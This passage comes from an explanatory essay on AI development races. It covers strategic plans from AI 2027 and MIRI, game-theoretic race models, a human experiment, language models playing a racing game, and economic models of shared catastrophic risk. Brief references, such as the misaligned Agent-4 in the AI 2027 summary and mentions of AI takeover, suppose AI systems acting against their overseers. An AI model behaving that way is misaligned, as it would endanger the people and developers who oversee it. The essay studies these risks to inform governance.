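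Plan B is the natural fallback if China won't agree to a deal. Plans A and B both deal with the rival that makes slowing down risky, but Plan A does it by agreement and Plan B by force. Using force would probably make a later agreement harder. Plan C resembles what OpenBrain does after the vote in *AI 2027*, when it uses its lead to work on safety. In discussion after publication, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

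Choosing among these plans requires an estimate of how much risk a slower pace would remove. Suppose that three companies are competing and that going from automated AI research to superintelligence takes 18 months. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75% if all three go at full speed, but about 40% if none may proceed without a safety case, a documented argument that the next system is safe enough. The rule then removes about 35 percentage points of risk, or nearly half. The remaining 40% is still more risk than almost anybody would accept in another industry.

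Both figures are judgements, because nobody has observed such a climb and there are no past cases to calculate them from. Someone who thinks that companies could easily write convincing but mistaken safety cases might put the second figure close to the first. The 40% also depends on all three companies following the rule. If only one does, the risk could be anywhere between the two figures, or higher than both if the most careful company can no longer compete.

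### MIRI's four paths

A 2025 research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team covers similar ground but sets out four strategic paths instead of a single story. The paths differ in whether they assume that developers race.

The first path is a halt, in which countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them. This path assumes that racing can be stopped, and much of the work is making that possible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the same team, later drafted an international agreement for such a halt. Under this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe AI applications. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties don't trust one another.

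In the second path, the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence before anyone else. This assumes racing almost by definition, although the winner might then use its lead to stop everyone else. Competition among American companies could end early while competition between countries intensified.

The third path leaves development to private companies under light-touch regulation. It allows companies to race forward but doesn't force any of them to, so it is the closest of the four to Cotra's premise.

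The fourth path relies on mutual threats of sabotage. Each country warns its rivals that it will disrupt any project that seems about to gain a decisive advantage. This path assumes that the countries want to race, but not that any of them gains such an advantage, because fear of sabotage holds them back. If the threats stop being credible, or if a country can hide its project, the race resumes.

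### What each scenario holds fixed

These scenarios address different questions because their authors hold different things fixed. In most of them, the author decides whether the developer slows down and then explores what follows.

| Scenario | What the author holds fixed | What changes or remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Magma | The company races forward and takes only basic precautions | Whether the training leads to a takeover |
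| Karnofsky's Magma | The company has six months to two years before a rival is likely to catch up | Which safety measures it uses, and whether they work |
| *AI 2027*, both endings | Agent-4 is misaligned, and DeepCent is two months behind and doesn't slow down | The committee's vote, but also the success of safety research and OpenBrain's share of computing power |
| The 2026 variant of *AI 2027* | Two more competitors are one month behind OpenBrain | How the competing AIs and their developers behave |
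| Plan A | The United States and China agree to a verified slowdown | How the deal works, and whether it lasts |
| MIRI's halt | Countries can agree to stop and can check compliance | How to design the agreement |
| MIRI's national project | The US government tries to get there first | Whether it succeeds, and what it does with its lead |
| MIRI's light-touch path | Governments leave private developers mostly free | Whether any developer holds back |
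| MIRI's sabotage path | Countries want to race but fear disruption | Whether the threats remain credible |

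## Why would a developer that fears disaster still cut safety to go faster?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to freeze a model they distrust because a rival is two months behind. In a story, the author decides how strong that pressure is, but game theory can derive its strength from stated assumptions about what each competitor wants and knows. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) does this for a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which every team wants to avoid a disaster but can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

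### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions), at the same time as the others. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. How much this helps depends on µ, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score. If µ is 1.5, skill can add up to 1.5 points, so it matters somewhat more than recklessness. If µ is close to 0, the teams hardly differ in skill, and the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes the fewest precautions.

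Only the winner's precautions affect what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude teams that would prefer a disaster to losing.

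### Where the teams stop cutting

The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

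Since the teams are all in the same position, suppose they all choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and letting a rival win at the same level of safety is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now has an extra ε chance of causing a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

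The team keeps cutting for as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more, so the teams take full precautions.

Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, both start with full precautions. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by two thirds of a point. The cut also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of half a point. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut safety until they reach s = 0.75. At that level the chance of disaster is 25%, so a win is worth only three quarters as much, and the gain from a further cut has shrunk to half a point, equal to the loss.

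Cutting safety leaves both teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives a formula for each team's average payoff. In this example, the payoff is half the winner's average level of safety, which is 0.5 if both teams take full precautions and 0.375 at the equilibrium. Each team would prefer the first outcome, but neither can bring it about alone, because a team that restores its own precautions mostly just makes the other more likely to win. The fear of disaster stops the teams from cutting safety all the way to zero, but it isn't enough to stop them from cutting it at all.

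With five teams instead of two, the risk rises from 25% to 70%. Each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so it is less likely to suffer from its own safety cuts, but a cut still raises its chance of winning by as much as before. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and to 40% with five.

### Why more information can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that each know their own capability but not their rivals', and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

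| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.1, µ = 1.5 | 0% | 18% | 7% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose its precautions as if it were average. If it learns that it is weak, it has less reason to be careful, because it will probably lose anyway and its recklessness can cause a disaster only if it wins. In the first row, a team that knows its own capability chooses s = c/2. The strongest possible team still chooses 0.75, as it would without knowing its capability, and every other team chooses less. The average winner has a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.5.

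When everyone knows everything, the risk depends on the size of the lead, Δ. The leader cuts its precautions, s, until the second team no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader cuts s to 0.3, because at that level the second team couldn't overtake it even with no precautions. The smaller the lead, the less careful the leader can be, and a leader that is only just ahead takes enormous risks.

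When enmity is lower, as in the third row, the order changes and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A trailing team with little enmity can see that it is behind and is fairly content to let the leader win, so the leader doesn't have to cut safety as much to stay ahead.

The last row bears most directly on a developer that fears disaster, because its two teams think losing is only a tenth as bad as a disaster. In total ignorance they take full precautions, but once each knows its own capability, the risk of disaster is 18%. A team with a capability of 0.55, for example, chooses s = 0.5. If it took full precautions instead, it would lose to every possible rival, including weaker ones that choose even less safety than 0.5. It would rather win at 0.5 than leave the AI to them. Expecting a more reckless team to win otherwise is enough to make a team cut its precautions, even if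 it is neither greedy nor spiteful. The colleague in Karnofsky's invented conversation reasons in much the same way.

More teams usually mean more danger, but private knowledge can also reverse this. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With µ = 5, where skill matters far more than skimping on safety, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins.

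The result about public knowledge depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a two-player version of the model, with a "decisiveness" parameter that sets how reliably a higher score wins, from a coin toss to Armstrong's certainty. They found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their illustration, the order reverses at a decisiveness of 6, where a team that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. With more luck than that, a small cut in safety adds little to a team's chance of winning, so close rivals undercut each other less aggressively. But they also proved that ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, so that part of the original finding remains true.

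Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and worrying less about safety. This fits their model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so the example can't show that clearer prospects of success caused the change.

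Given the finding about information, Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep what they know secret when enmity is high, but noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on openness for that reason. If the model is right, openness could be dangerous until a deal limits what the companies do with the information, but such a deal may be impossible without openness.

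### What the model takes for granted

No team in the model can drop out of the race. Even a team that takes every precaution (s = 1) enters the race and builds the AI if it wins. The model therefore assumes something close to racing forward and can't provide evidence for it. It does support Cotra's suspicion that racing and carelessness go together, because teams that are all committed to building the AI lead each other to take fewer precautions.

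The model also has exactly one winner. A real company that comes second can still sell its product, copy the leader's methods and try again with the next model, so a narrow defeat is less damaging. In the model, this would mean lower enmity and therefore less risk. But if several companies each build a dangerous system, the world runs the risk several times. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, and the race became more dangerous because each side bears less of the consequences of its own choice.

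The teams choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, so none can respond to a rival's choice, offer to be careful if the other is, or punish a team that cheats. Later models allow this, and some of them give more hopeful results. Armstrong and colleagues imagined that real teams would reach the equilibrium by reducing their safety a little at a time in response to one another, but they calculated only the equilibrium itself.

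Finally, the model includes only the teams' own gains and losses, so harm to anyone else doesn't affect the equilibrium. A disaster is worth 0 to each team whether it ruins one company or kills everyone on Earth. People outside the race would suffer from the disaster and may not care which team succeeds, so they would want full precautions in every row of the table.

The value of e is probably the biggest weakness in applying these numbers to AI takeover. The 25% and 70% figures hold only if teams consider a rival's *safe* success as bad as a catastrophe. With two ignorant teams and µ = 1.5, cutting begins only if e is above 0.75. A chief executive who sincerely believes that a disaster could mean extinction should have a much lower e, unless they think a rival's victory would itself be a catastrophe, as some people think of a victory by an authoritarian government. In the model, such an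 executive would still cut precautions for fear of someone more reckless, but usually by much less.

So the model shows that a race can lead developers who fear disaster to take risks they all regret. It doesn't show how large the effect is in reality, because nobody has measured e or µ for AI companies. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) republished *Racing to the precipice* in *AI and Society*, they wrote that its practical lessons depend on whether the results hold in more realistic models.

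### An experiment with people

Researchers can test, at least on a small scale, whether people behave like the teams in such a model. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. They adapted the game from an earlier theoretical model by Han and other colleagues, *To regulate or not* (2019).

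The software paired each participant with another, and each played the part of a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid better in the short run:

| Choices in a round | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 unit each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 to the Safe player, 2.4 to the Unsafe player |
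| Both Unsafe | 2 units each |

The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything they had earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no setback and kept their small earnings.

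Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. At the two higher levels of risk, both players do worse by racing than by staying safe. But a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets only 5.4, less than they would get by also choosing Unsafe, even in the 90% version. Players are also tempted to cheat just a little. In a nine-round game of the 60% version, a single Unsafe move against someone who always plays Safe wins the whole prize, with less than a 7% chance of a setback.

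#### How they played

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round onwards people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. The researchers also expected each person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe, but it did not.

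The researchers added the 10% version after the first results differed from what the theory predicted. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in this version, more often than in the others. The difference from each of the other versions is small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, after correcting for multiple comparisons). It is also hard to interpret, because the researchers ran this version months later and 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the versions were no longer significant.

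The participants responded remarkably little to the danger. When simulated players of the game tend to copy strategies that earn more, their Unsafe choices fall from about 98% when the maximum risk is 60% to about 2% when it is 90%. To make the simulation resemble the real participants, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make this copying much weaker and add more random switching.

#### Did falling behind drive the unsafe choices?

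When the data didn't support their predictions, they looked for other patterns in 2,888 individual decisions. In the clearest one, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8, provided the player had just chosen Safe and the two were about level.

The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis excludes each player's first move (p = 0.11). When a player's own last move was Unsafe, the relationship reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the preregistered statistical model, which gives each pair its own baseline, both the opponent's last move (p = 0.057)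 and the player's position (p = 0.064) narrowly miss significance.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that there are also problems with reading any of this as cause and effect. A player's position results from earlier choices, so someone inclined to choose Unsafe tends to end up in front. This could hide a real effect of falling behind, or distort its size. The setback rule also matters, because a player who stays behind cannot suffer a setback. A trailing player therefore risks nothing by choosing Unsafe unless it lets them catch up. A company that falls behind in AI has no such protection from a global disaster.

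Theory doesn't always predict that laggards will be reckless either. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of rival countries, a country that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. So the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is a reasonable hypothesis for a better experiment to test, but this one supports it only weakly. It gives stronger evidence that people tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves, as earlier experiments on repeated games would suggest.

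### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human data. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study extends their work and is not an independent check on it. Each of seven models played against itself, producing 60 records of play per model, compared with 340 from people.

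The models differed enormously. Over the first five rounds, these were the shares of Unsafe choices:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched the human average, but it didn't play like a person. The best predictor of a person's next move was the opponent's previous one, which accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in Pham and colleagues' analysis. For GPT-5.4-nano the figure was 7%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 came close to the human pattern, at 51%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent did the same, so their moves matched, which made Opus 5 look more responsive to its opponent than it was.

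People also varied much more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the records by similarity in their sequences of moves and found eleven groups, all of which included people. But 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe groups, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two, where both sides chose Safe in the first round.

The instructions affected the models' choices more than anything in the game did. Pham and colleagues told some models how willing the executive they were playing was to take risks, using a six-step scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. An instruction is quite different from a personal trait, but the comparison shows how easily an experimenter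 could get a language model to produce either a reckless race or a careful one.

In races with three to five players, the number of players had no consistent effect on how often models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it in 16% of its decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This doesn't contradict Armstrong's result about extra teams, because each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payments and lengthened the instructions.

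The language models may not all have played the game as intended. Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on which of two arbitrary letters stood for Safe. A larger model may well do better, but a sensible-looking sequence of moves doesn't prove that it understood the stakes.

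### From a £2 prize to an AI company

The language models' choices are very weak evidence about how companies would behave. Executives, investors, staff and regulators shape a company's decisions, and they are very different from a chatbot that has just read a page of rules. If anything, the results are a reason not to use such simulations to forecast how a real race would go.

The human experiment is only slightly more relevant. Someone who risks £2 against an anonymous stranger has no employees who might resign, no reputation to protect and no government watching. They may also be careless because so little is at stake, or choose Unsafe to make a dull task more interesting. A company faces much stronger pressures in both directions, so we can't tell whether 56% is too high or too low as a guide to corporate behaviour.

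The tendency to answer one unsafe move with another is more likely to carry over from the experiment to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on the size of the prize and has an obvious equivalent in business. If a company releases a model after a week of testing, its rivals have a reason to shorten their own tests. But people in the experiment were also more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had, which suggests that when one developer visibly holds back, others might sometimes do the same.

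Neither study tests whether competition itself causes the risk-taking. Every participant had a rival, so the studies have no comparison group of people developing the same technology alone. Participants also couldn't stop and keep their winnings. After a setback, the winner lost everything, but the other player was unaffected. In an AI race, the feared disaster would hurt the losers too, which should give each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, and perhaps to slow down if that would help them be careful.

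## Does a danger shared by all rivals make them hold back?

A developer may want its rivals to be careful because their disaster would ruin it too, but that doesn't obviously give it a reason to be careful itself. Recent economic models of this situation give very different results. In one, the size of the disaster has no effect on when the players act. In another, two companies that care only about profit slow to a safe pace without government help if the danger is large enough. In a third, the danger makes companies hold back somewhat, but they still finish in about a quarter of the time they would take under a common rule.

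Much of the disagreement is about whether a company that holds back makes the disaster any less likely.

### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, models the last stage of a race between two rivals, when either could deploy AGI. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and it is then worth V to whoever deployed it first and nothing to the other. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

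- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

A player prefers leading to following when the leader's payoff is higher. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition is V > I/π regardless of the size of D.

Suppose that deploying costs 10, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each player loses D = 100 in a catastrophe. Each player would rather deploy than let the rival deploy once V is above 20, but deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". At V = 60, a player expects to lose 30 by deploying and 50 by letting the rival deploy. If D rises to 1,000, the suicide region stretches from 20 to 1,020. Players still deploy once V is above 20, but their expected loss at that point is much larger.

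Tan argues that nuclear deterrence differs from an AGI race because a country that doesn't strike first can normally expect to survive. The more destructive a war would be, the less attractive striking first becomes compared with waiting. In the AGI race he describes, waiting protects nobody, because a rival's failure is just as deadly as one's own.

Fear can even speed up deployment if the players distrust each other's competence. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. With D = 100, the value of V at which a player prefers to deploy falls from 20 to 10. With D = 200, it falls to zero. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". The cautious team in the 2013 model had much the same motive when it cut its precautions to keep the AI away from a more reckless rival.

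Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", an accident that falls short of catastrophe, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. He reasons that an accident would make people expect a larger D, which cancels out of his formula. But an accident might also make both players think their systems are less safe. In the same formula, lowering π from 50% to 25% doubles the threshold from 20 to 40, so a warning shot could cause some delay.

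The biggest problem with the cancellation result is that it omits the case where neither player deploys. At V = 60, both would then get zero, which is better than losing 30 or 50. Tan leaves this case out because he assumes the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating whatever the other player does. He acknowledges that holding back can be a stable outcome for both players in a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), where they choose beforehand whether to race.

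Tan's assumption has some justification. If both players expect someone to deploy next month, each would want to deploy a day earlier, and the same is true of that day, and so on back to the present. But this reasoning works only if there is a date by which somebody would certainly deploy. Tan says that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from being able to deploy would again weigh the full harm of a catastrophe. So the cancellation applies to a player who is confident that its rival is about to deploy anyway.

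Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption and get nearly the opposite result. In their model, each of two countries either races to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to put safety first. A country that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system causes no catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe therefore doesn't cancel out when a country compares racing with pausing, and if that harm is great enough, both countries pause out of self-interest.

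If the harm from the shared danger is lower, the result depends on how close the rivals are and what they expect of each other. Evenly matched countries may both race. In other cases, each country would be willing to pause if it trusted the other to do the same, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because experts and the public have become more worried about losing control of AI.

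Tan proposes a penalty that only the deploying player pays. It doesn't cancel out of his equations, so it delays deployment. He calculates that the penalty would have to be 2D to make the player wait until the expected benefits cover the harm to both sides, and he concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage from global ruin. Sharing the winnings also works. In the example above, guaranteeing the follower about 45% of V would eliminate the suicide region. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, because they don't change the payoffs.

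### Two companies that can change their speed

Tan's players make a single decision that they can't reverse. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) instead models two companies that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time.

The companies share a safety line, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. The line advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable company's model is on or below the line. If that model is above the line, both companies face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard can grow as the leading model gets further above the line. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

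Each unit of capability a company gains raises its own profit by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β. Both profits therefore grow if the companies advance together, at a rate of α − β when they race.

#### When pacing pays more than racing

Suppose the companies start level, exactly on the safety line. They could pace, which here means moving along the line together at speed g. Their profits would grow at g(α − β), with no risk. Or they could both race. Their profits would then grow at α − β, but with a hazard rate that we can call λ and treat as constant for now. Future profits are worth less by a discount rate r, and the hazard works like extra discounting, because the companies only receive those profits if there has been no disaster. For each unit of initial profit, the two options are worth:

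- pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that both companies give up by pacing, so pacing is worthwhile if the hazard they avoid is at least as large. If the hazard rises with distance from the line, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

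In one example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The companies give up growth of 0.5 by pacing, which is less than the hazard, so pacing is more profitable. It is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, compared with about 0.345 for racing.

These rates look strange because the unit of time is arbitrary. If we call it 30 years, the example has a discount rate of 10% a year, a hazard of 3% a year, and a loss of growth from pacing of about 1.7 percentage points a year. AI companies might have far more growth to lose. If pacing cost both of them 40 percentage points of growth a year, the hazard would have to be at least 0.4 a year, which is roughly a one-in-three chance of disaster in the first year. (Growth that fast couldn't last forever, as the model assumes, so this is only a rough indication.)

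#### When companies will actually pace

Both companies can prefer pacing and still end up racing. Suppose a company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race no matter what. Only the leading model determines the risk, so the leader can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to speed g. But it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit at the full rate. When both companies slow down, each loses less because it benefits from the other's restraint. So it takes a much larger hazard to make the leader slow down alone.

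This gives two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

These results assume that companies respond only to their current positions and the safety line. If they can also respond to past behaviour, each can threaten to race forever if the other ever speeds up. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can keep both companies pacing permanently under the same condition, that pacing is at least as good for them as racing.

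The example's hazard of 0.9 is in the middle range, where the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader on the safety line and a rival slightly behind it, changing only what the leader expects the rival to do. If the leader expects the rival to catch up and then pace, it slows down. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races immediately, because that is worth 0.345 to it, compared with about 0.340 for slowing down until the rival catches up.

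In this model, a company that is behind always races to catch up. A leader slightly above the safety line pauses until safety research catches up, but a leader too far above it keeps racing forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the hazard for too long. Companies that would have been willing to pace can therefore get so far above the line that pacing is no longer in their interest.

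Faster safety research makes pacing easier because companies have to slow down less. If the hazard above the line is a constant 0.9 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, both below the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so pacing is also easier if companies care about the harm to everyone else.

### What happens when rivals can't see each other's best models?

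The analysis so far assumes that each company can see how capable the other is. In reality, a developer may use its best model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival can see the capability only once the company deploys it.

A company can now pretend to pace while it races. By the time its rival notices, the company has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't take away by racing in response. The longer the delay, the more the cheater gains before the punishment starts. Whatever the delay, pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff and possible at or above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, the companies can sustain it only if the delay is short enough.

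With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the line, their formula gives these payoffs:

| Delay before the rival notices | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing therefore fails once the delay exceeds about 0.61, which is a little over seven months if time is measured in years. The example isn't based on data from real companies.

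Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could help sustain pacing by letting an outside evaluator work inside it and report on its unreleased models. Their example is METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. With such an evaluator in place, rivals would find out about a breach sooner.

This version of the model assumes that a hidden AI system brings neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. In practice, using the system internally could bring both. It would make cheating more attractive by speeding up the company's research, but it would also expose the company to the danger earlier.

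Visibility helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the companies can react to what they see, so each can hold back on the condition that the other does too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, visibility usually made the teams take more risks.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), a companion paper, considers companies that can stop but never restart. The risk ends once both companies have stopped. If each immediately sees when the other stops, they go no further than the point where a company knows that if it stops, its rival will want to stop too. That point may still be well beyond where a company without serious competition would stop. With one set of illustrative numbers, a company whose rival never left the starting point would stop at a capability of 1.9, while two real competitors would stop together at about 3.5.

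If news of a stop travels too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain. Too little trust has the same effect, because if each company thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both keep going, even if neither is that kind. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection doesn't always help. At middling levels of trust, it can tempt each company to wait until it has seen the other stop, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

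### Three labs and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds labs up. It considers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and keeps to that share throughout. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also keeps each dangerous model along the way in use for longer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

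The racing labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The last two figures are the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgements. If the labs all followed a rule that maximises their combined payoff, they would devote 0.06% of their computing power to capability research, take 69 months, and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

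#### Why the labs turn down extra safety

Gan measures what the labs give up by calculating the "value of a month", the reduction in total hazard from delaying the end of the takeoff by one more month. When the labs are racing, it is 8.3% a month. A lab turns down this extra safety because its hurdle, the reduction it would demand in return for a month's delay, is just as high. The hurdle has three parts:

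- Discounting contributes 0.25%, because the lab would rather have its payoff sooner. This is the only part that remains under the common rule.
- Ignoring harm to the other labs contributes 0.5%. A catastrophe would cost all three labs their value, but each lab counts only its own loss.
- Competing for the prize contributes 7.5%. The prize is commercial leadership, which accounts for half of the industry's final value, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by about 2.5.

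Gan then removes the two competitive forces separately:

| What the labs respond to | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for the prize and ignore harm to each other | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize but count harm to each other | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They ignore harm to each other, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
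| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follows from his formula for arrival dates.)

A shared danger makes these labs hold back a great deal when there is no prize for speed, but a prize outweighs that caution. Without one, even a lab that cares only about its own loss cuts research to 0.33%.

The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count the harm to each other, removing the prize eliminates only the last 39%. The order matters because the effects of the prize and of ignoring harm to others multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm responds three times as strongly to any private reward for speed. The average over both orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%,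 the average falls to 44%, and ignoring harm to others becomes the larger factor.

#### More labs, or one careful lab

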